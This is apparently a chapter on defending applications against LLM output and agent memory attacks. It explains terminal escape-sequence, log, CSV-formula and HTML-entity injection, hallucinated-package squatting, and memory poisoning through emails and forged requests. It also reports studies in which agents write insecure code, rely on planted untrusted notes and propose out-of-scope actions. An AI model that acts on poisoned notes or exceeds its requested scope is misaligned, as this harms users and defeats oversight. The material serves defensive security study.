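A terminal is the text window in which developers type commands, and many coding agents run inside one. As well as displaying text, a terminal responds to control sequences, which begin with an invisible escape character and can change the colour of text, move the cursor or clear the screen. A program only has to print a sequence for it to take effect.

A model might copy such a sequence from a file into its summary of the file. A sequence that only turns the text red is a nuisance, but one that moves the cursor back and writes over an earlier line may show the developer something different from what the model wrote. This matters if the hidden line described a command that needs approval. OWASP added this terminal weakness to its entry in 2026.

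The program that displays the reply can remove all control characters except line breaks and tabs, or show them in visible form. If the developers want coloured text, the program can add its own colours afterwards. An HTML encoder doesn't help, because it normally leaves the escape character unchanged.

In a plain text log, the important character is the line break. Many logs use one line for each event, so a line break in a model's reply can start what looks like a new event:

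`10:42 reply: Your parcel is on its way.`

`10:43 refund approved by supervisor`

Both lines could come from a single reply, and an investigator or a program that counts approvals could not easily tell. The usual solution is to write each event in a structured format such as JSON, which represents a line break inside a value as `\n`, so the whole reply stays in one field.

A log entry that is safe in JSON can still contain HTML that runs in a browser-based dashboard, or a control sequence that takes effect when someone decodes the entry and prints it in a terminal. Each program that displays the log therefore has to encode the text again for its own output. Encoding does not remove secrets, which were the problem with the audit log in Microsoft's toolkit.

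Spreadsheet programs usually treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. If the shop's weekly report contains a chat reply that reads `=2+3`, the manager who opens it sees 5. Some programs also treat a leading plus sign, hyphen or at sign as the start of a formula, so a reply that begins with a hyphen as a bullet point can produce an error. More seriously, a formula could send out data from the rest of the sheet, because formulas can refer to other cells and some programs have functions that contact a web address.

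A formula in a model-generated report is easy to overlook because the report may be a valid CSV file, which separates values with commas. CSV software puts quotation marks around a value that contains a comma, but those marks only show where the value begins and ends. A spreadsheet program removes them and then evaluates the formula.

The safest fix is to create a real spreadsheet file and mark the cells as text. If the report must be a CSV file, developers often put an apostrophe or a space before the risky character. This works in many spreadsheet programs, but the extra character stays in the data when any other software imports the file.

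### Generated code that runs later

Code written by a model may run on a developer's computer or in an automated build days after a policy check approved saving it. Its safety then depends heavily on how often such code is insecure and on who checks it.

#### Working code with security flaws

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six coding agents on 450 tasks. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the source code. The agents had to rewrite the missing code from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

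Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code in only 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports uploaded archives. It wrote its own tests and found and fixed a bug with corrupt files. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a file parser whose default settings let an uploaded file create arbitrary objects in the program. A user who tried the feature with normal files would have had no reason to suspect the vulnerability.

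The results varied a lot with the kind of weakness:

| Weakness | Working and secure, all six agents |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| File and path handling | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Requests to forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute this to what each defense requires. An agent can infer from the code that it needs to check a memory limit, but somebody has to specify which data a company wants to keep private. The last row amounts to one success in 144 attempts. It covers only eight of the 150 vulnerabilities, but the result is poor enough that the small sample hardly matters.

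Every task behind the 25.1% came from a place where a real project had a flaw, and the researchers favored difficult cases, so the figure does not estimate how much AI-written code is secure in general. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two other measurements. In one, 45% of generated samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. In the other, 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub contained at least one detectable weakness. The GitHub files are the closest to everyday code, but the 12.1% is probably too low because scanners miss flaws that have no recognizable pattern.

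Insecure code already in a project can also make an agent's output less secure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one where similar code was secure and one where it was insecure. Across 20 pairs from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. In 96 tasks that required a new web application, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours. The agents probably had less reason to copy the neighbouring applications because they were unrelated to the new one.

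#### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries. A model sometimes outputs the name of a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for someone to install it.

The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models didn't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models with 199,840 samples. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, and the one open model was in the same range as the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of replies to coding requests contained an invented name.

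Smaller models that run on a user's own computer may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models (21.7%) as invented. Only about half of the flagged names were absent from the registry, and the others existed but looked suspicious. The true rate was therefore closer to 11%.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to do this often yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of these contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

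Allowing only packages that the company has already approved works better than checking whether a package exists before installing it. An existence check catches a name that nobody has registered, which is harmless, but misses one that an attacker has registered. The approved list slows developers down when they need a new package, but that is also when a person should look at the name.

#### Review, scanning and sandboxing

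Asking a model to review code helps, but it misses many flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases and missed it in about 30%. The researchers asked only agents whose code was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about secure code.

Reminding an agent about security before it writes code also helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of results that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. A second model might catch some of what the first missed, since different agents succeeded on different tasks. But for 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent produced a result that was both working and secure.

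Human reviewers can supply the knowledge that the models lack, such as which customers may see which records, but only if they read the code. Sun and colleagues report that developers review a declining share of it.

Automatic scanners search code for known patterns, such as a query that a program assembles from pieces of text. They can run on every change and apply the same checks each time. They are much less useful for access rules, because code that shows a record to the wrong customer can look exactly like code that shows it to the right one.

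A sandbox is especially valuable for installing packages and running tests, since a malicious package may run its own code during installation. If the sandbox has no network access or passwords, that code has little to steal. But the finished application needs its database and network connection to work. A sandbox won't stop it from showing one customer's orders to another, because the application is supposed to have access to those orders.

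### Why one filter can't serve every destination

A company might hope to avoid all this work by putting a single filter between the model and everything else. But as with the apostrophe in O'Brien, text that is ordinary in one destination can be active in another. The table shows what happens to four harmless pieces of text when software passes them on without encoding:

| Model's text | On a web page | As a Jinja2 template | In a CSV file opened as a spreadsheet | In a plain text log |
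|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<b>sale</b>` | The word "sale" in bold | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `{{ 2 + 3 }}` | Unchanged | 5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `=2+3` | Unchanged | Unchanged | 5 | Unchanged |
| A line break | A space | A line break | A new row, unless the value is in quotation marks | A new entry |

A filter that removed everything other software might treat as syntax would have to delete angle brackets, double braces, leading equals signs and line breaks from every reply. The assistant could no longer write a reply with two paragraphs or explain how to make text bold in HTML.

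Encoding all output for HTML doesn't work either. The formula `=2+3` contains no characters that HTML encoding changes, so a spreadsheet still evaluates it to 5.

A filter can fail even when its designers know where the output will go. OSV's *CVE-2026-43900* describes another flaw in DeepChat, whose sanitizer searched drawings for a forbidden word that marks a script. HTML allows any letter to be written as a numeric code, which the browser converts back into a letter before it interprets the page. The sanitizer searched before that conversion, so it missed the encoded word, and the browser could run the script when a user interacted with the drawing.

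It is therefore better for applications to store the model's original text and encode a copy each time they send it somewhere. If the shop later adds a destination, it can still use the stored replies and will only need to add an encoder for that destination.

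## Output that people, memory stores and other models read

Encoding works because the destination has a syntax, but the sentence "Acme's account number is now 4471" contains nothing to encode. If the sentence is false, the harm comes from a reader understanding it, whether that reader is an employee, another model or an agent retrieving it from memory.

No encoding rule exists for output that people, memory stores and other models read. Protecting these readers depends on knowing where a statement came from or comparing it with a more reliable record.

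### A note that outlasts its source

Many agents have a memory. The software saves notes during one session, searches them in later sessions and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), the search ranks notes by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy.

Suppose the shop's purchasing assistant processes an email in March that gives a new bank account for Acme, and the model saves the number as a note. In April an employee asks the assistant to pay Acme's $8,000 invoice. The software retrieves the note, and the model proposes a payment to the new account. The employee requested the payment, Acme is an approved vendor, and the amount is within the limit. A policy that checks only those facts allows the call, even though the account number came from a month-old email that isn't part of the request.

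Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a similar attack on AI browsers, which combine a web browser with an assistant that has a memory. They say they constructed the scenario by analogy with documented attacks. A signed-in user visits a hostile page, which makes the browser send a request to the assistant's memory service. The browser attaches the user's credentials automatically. If the service doesn't verify that the user intended the request, it saves a false statement about where an institution receives payments. Weeks later, the user asks for payment instructions and the assistant repeats the statement.

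Ordinary web protections against forged requests would block that route, but the same statement could still enter memory through an email. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore also recommend recording each note's source, asking users to confirm important changes, and treating retrieved notes as untrusted.

### Screening notes by their content

The simplest defense is to inspect a note before saving it to memory. Version 1.1.0 of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit had a component that checked notes for 13 patterns of injected instructions and code, but Microsoft's April 2026 assessment found that the toolkit's adapters didn't call that component. Nothing inspected notes on retrieval either, so a bad note already in memory would have stayed in use. Even if the adapters had called the component, a plain sentence with an account number would probably have matched none of its patterns.

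*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a stronger screen, which detected 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. However, it refused none of the 360 poisoned memories. A screen that recognizes hidden instructions well can still fail to stop false statements, because they look like true ones.

Estimating how believable a note is doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a false note can earn a high score by sounding confident. It limits the score by the note's source:

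trust = min(source trust, content trust)

If an outside email has a source trust of 0.2 and its confident wording scores 0.9, the resulting trust score is 0.2. Averaging the two would give 0.55, so an attacker could raise the score by wording the email more confidently.

A score based on the source is useful only if the software still has a record of the source. Agents often summarize their own notes, and a summary may keep "Acme's account is 4471" but omit the email it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, because the outside claim now looks like the agent's own knowledge. The paper's remedy is to fix each note's authority, based on its origin, when the software first saves the note.

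An auditor can also reconstruct the connection afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks data into storage and back out. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. It works offline, so it could show what led to the payment to the wrong account but not stop it.

### What source labels cost

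*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested source labels, confirmation and expiry on six current models. Each model acted as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, repeated five times with different data. For each model, outside documents contained 150 planted items, such as false account numbers. A request on the same topic as the planted item followed 1 to 40 sessions later.

In the first condition, notes did not record their source. In the second, the software marked notes from outside documents as untrusted, let the model see the labels, and deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions. In the third, the software also held any payment or message that relied on an untrusted note until the user had seen the source and confirmed the value.

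The last three columns come from separate runs with no planted items:

| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct without involving the user: no defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
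| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

For four of the models, a visible label was nearly enough protection. It did not stop Llama, which used an untrusted note in 347 of the 349 cases where only untrusted notes were available for an action. A company that relies on visible labels could therefore lose the protection by changing models, which is a strong reason to enforce the labels in software.

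The identical 86% in the last column comes from the design of the test. Each run had 15 legitimate facts from outside, and each required one exchange with the user the first time an action needed it. Fifteen exchanges in 105 requests is 14%, which leaves 86%. After each exchange, the software stored the value as the user's own statement, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of payments. A company with stable suppliers would rarely need one.

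When labels were shown but not enforced, the cautious models repeated questions that users had already answered, because of how the software merged notes in its memory. It combined notes on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. After a user confirmed Acme's account, the next merge could combine that answer with the old email and mark both as untrusted, so the model asked again. In this condition, 80 of Gemini's 155 questions concerned something the user had already answered. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted notes, and the repeated questions stopped.

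Expiry limits how long a false note stays in memory, but it also deletes true ones. With enforcement, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama lacked a needed detail in 1% to 4% of requests, compared with none before. Source labels also let the software delete every note that came from the planted documents when Motwani withdrew them at the end of a run. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved items remained, because nothing connected them to the documents.

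The zeros in the enforced column are less certain than they look, because the planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defense. Llama's 5% comes entirely from cases where the simulated user approved a false value, which happened one time in ten. When the user approved half of the false values, the figure rose to 15%. The simulated user also always knew the right answer when asked, whereas a real employee might look up Acme's account in the same false email.

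### Messages between agents

In a system with several agents, one model's output becomes part of another model's input. The shop might have one agent that summarizes customers' emails and another that issues refunds. The refund agent receives only the summary. Because the summary comes from the company's own software, its contents look more trustworthy than they are.

A digital signature can prove that the summarizing agent sent the text and that nobody changed it on the way, but the text may still carry a customer's hidden instruction. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) therefore argues that the record of a message's origin has to stay attached after delivery. The receiving agent should attach that record to anything it derives from the message and check the record before a protected operation.

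FORGE's dependency graph includes messages between agents. Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE with OpenClaw, a personal agent framework in which agents can share a memory. One agent can pass private information to another by saving it there, without sending a message, so FORGE's rules had to cover that memory as a separate channel.

#### SafeFlow's labels

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense of the same name against harmful tasks made up of steps that could each be part of a legitimate job. For example, one agent reads a credential, a second rewrites the text that contains it, and a third sends the text outside the company.

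SafeFlow handles such a task in four steps:

1. A model labels the request with the risks it involves, using a fixed list of seven labels such as "credential access" and "external send".
2. Ordinary software copies the labels along every delegation, message and rewrite.
3. The software holds back irreversible steps, such as sending an email or deleting a file.
4. When the whole path is known, fixed rules release or discard the held steps.

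The researchers tested it on four benchmarks of harmful tasks. The figures for completed tasks are averages over the four:

| Protection | Harmful tasks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 95.0% |
| SafeFlow, all seven labels cross between agents | 12.7% | 90.6% |
| SafeFlow, only three labels cross | 22.8% | 88.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the rules at the end were the same. Harmful tasks succeeded nearly twice as often when four of the labels stayed with the agent that first received them. A check on the last agent's action needs information from the first agent that can't be recovered from the action alone.

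SafeFlow's guarantee is weaker than FORGE's because a model assigns the labels and reconstructs part of the context. When Dai and colleagues disguised the tasks to hide that evidence, 20.9% to 24.5% of them succeeded, still far below the 85.9% average without a defense.

Labels don't catch accidental errors either, such as a summary that says a kettle arrived broken when the customer complained only about its colour. Microsoft's April assessment lists this as a gap in its toolkit, which had no way to detect an error spreading from one agent to another.

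### People who read an answer

A person can receive model output as a reader, who uses an answer to form a belief or do some work, or as an approver, who decides whether a particular action may go ahead. The policy layer normally has no part in what a reader receives, and the danger there is what OWASP called overreliance. When an approver is involved, the layer has already paused the action until that person decides.

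In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers find mistakes that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six people who knew some Python completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and participants could read the code, test it or question the agent.

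Participants fixed 28 of 71 such flaws, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so confidence was almost no help in telling whether they had fixed the flaw. Time was a better sign, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 on the others.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the flaws and the six beginners 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure may have made people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

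These were short laboratory tasks with code that participants had no stake in, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the rates shouldn't be applied directly to a shop's employees. But the study is good evidence against relying on a human reader as a check. Software can help more by making conflicts visible. For example, if the assistant writes that a customer's return deadline is May 30, the page can show the deadline from the order database beside it.

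### People who approve an action

Suppose the refund agent asks for approval with the words "Refund O'Brien 450 dollars for a faulty kettle", and the policy layer is holding this call:

`refund(order=12346, amount=450)`

If the screen shows only the model's description, the employee approves that description, but the software executes the call, which refunds a stranger's order. The description is also model output, so it is weak evidence about the call. The screen should display the operation and arguments from the held call, along with facts that ordinary software looks up, such as the name on order 12346. The approval should apply only to that exact call.

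Exact parameters don't always show what a command will do, since a short command can start a script that does almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't include what would happen to the files. When the parameters don't show a command's effects, an approver needs a preview of them, such as a list of the files that would change.

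#### How carefully people approve

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who reviewed code closely were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for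 use. These habits are self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible when little is at stake.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly observed the decisions of 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, participants decided whether to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

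| Who decides | Out-of-scope requests that participants approved | All out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| A model first, then the participant | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| The participant's own rules | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

Writing rules gave the weakest protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions when an action was proposed, and at that point people tended to say yes. The 67% rate isn't directly comparable with the others because it excludes actions that a participant's rules had already settled.

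The 40% approval rate probably overstates carelessness. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people in the first group approved and many may have welcomed. Without it, the approval rate in that group falls to 66 of 204, or 32%. That is still high, given that every prompt accurately described the action, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People need accurate information, but they also have to compare it with what they asked for.

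Sending more actions to a human reviewer can let more harmful ones through. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions a day. One policy layer sends the reviewer 20 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those eight, or about seven. Another sends 200 actions, including all ten harmful ones, but the tired reviewer catches only 60% of the ten, or six. These numbers are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire. In its model, the safest escalation rate is below 100%. The paper didn't test this on people, so the best rate for a real team is unknown.

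### Whether a later action check is enough

Someone might object that this matters less than it seems, because a false note, a misleading message or a wrong answer can hurt the company only when something happens as a result. On this view, if every consequential operation passes a policy check, the company doesn't need to check the text as well.

This argument holds for some harms. If the vendor registry contains Acme's real account number and a rule compares it with the number in each payment, the false note from March can't redirect the money, no matter how it got into memory, how many agents repeated it or how convincing it was. Motwani's results also support the argument, because enforcement at the moment of action stopped nearly everything, even for Llama, which had saved every planted item. But those rules depended on labels recording each note's source, which the software had attached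 when it saved the notes.

The argument needs two conditions. The harm must require an action that the policy layer checks, and the policy must be able to recognize the action as harmful:

| Result of the model's text | Does an action check examine the harmful step? | Could a rule recognize the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an account that isn't in the registry | Yes | Yes |
| The agent refunds goods that arrived undamaged | Yes | Probably not, without a record of their condition |
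| A customer wrongly believes the return deadline has passed and gives up | No | There is no action to judge |
| A chat reply reveals a supplier's confidential price | Only if replies count as actions | Yes, if the price kept its label |
| An employee copies a false account number into the bank's website | No, the employee acts outside the agent | Only if the bank or another system compares it with the registry |

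The harm is done in the third row when the customer believes the answer, and in the fourth when the customer reads the reply. After that point, no check can withdraw the price.

The last row is easy to underestimate because an agent may look safe in a test that counts only its own actions. In Motwani's test, some requests told the assistant to pay an invoice, while others asked it only to add details to a draft payment sheet. When an untrusted note was all it had, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used the note for an action in 275 cases, but used it for a draft in 74 of 156. The enforced rules didn't require confirmation for drafts, and a planted value in a draft didn't count as a successful attack.

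That is a reasonable way to score an agent, but an employee may later use the sheet to make payments. The sheet should therefore show that Acme's new account number came from an email and that nobody has confirmed it.
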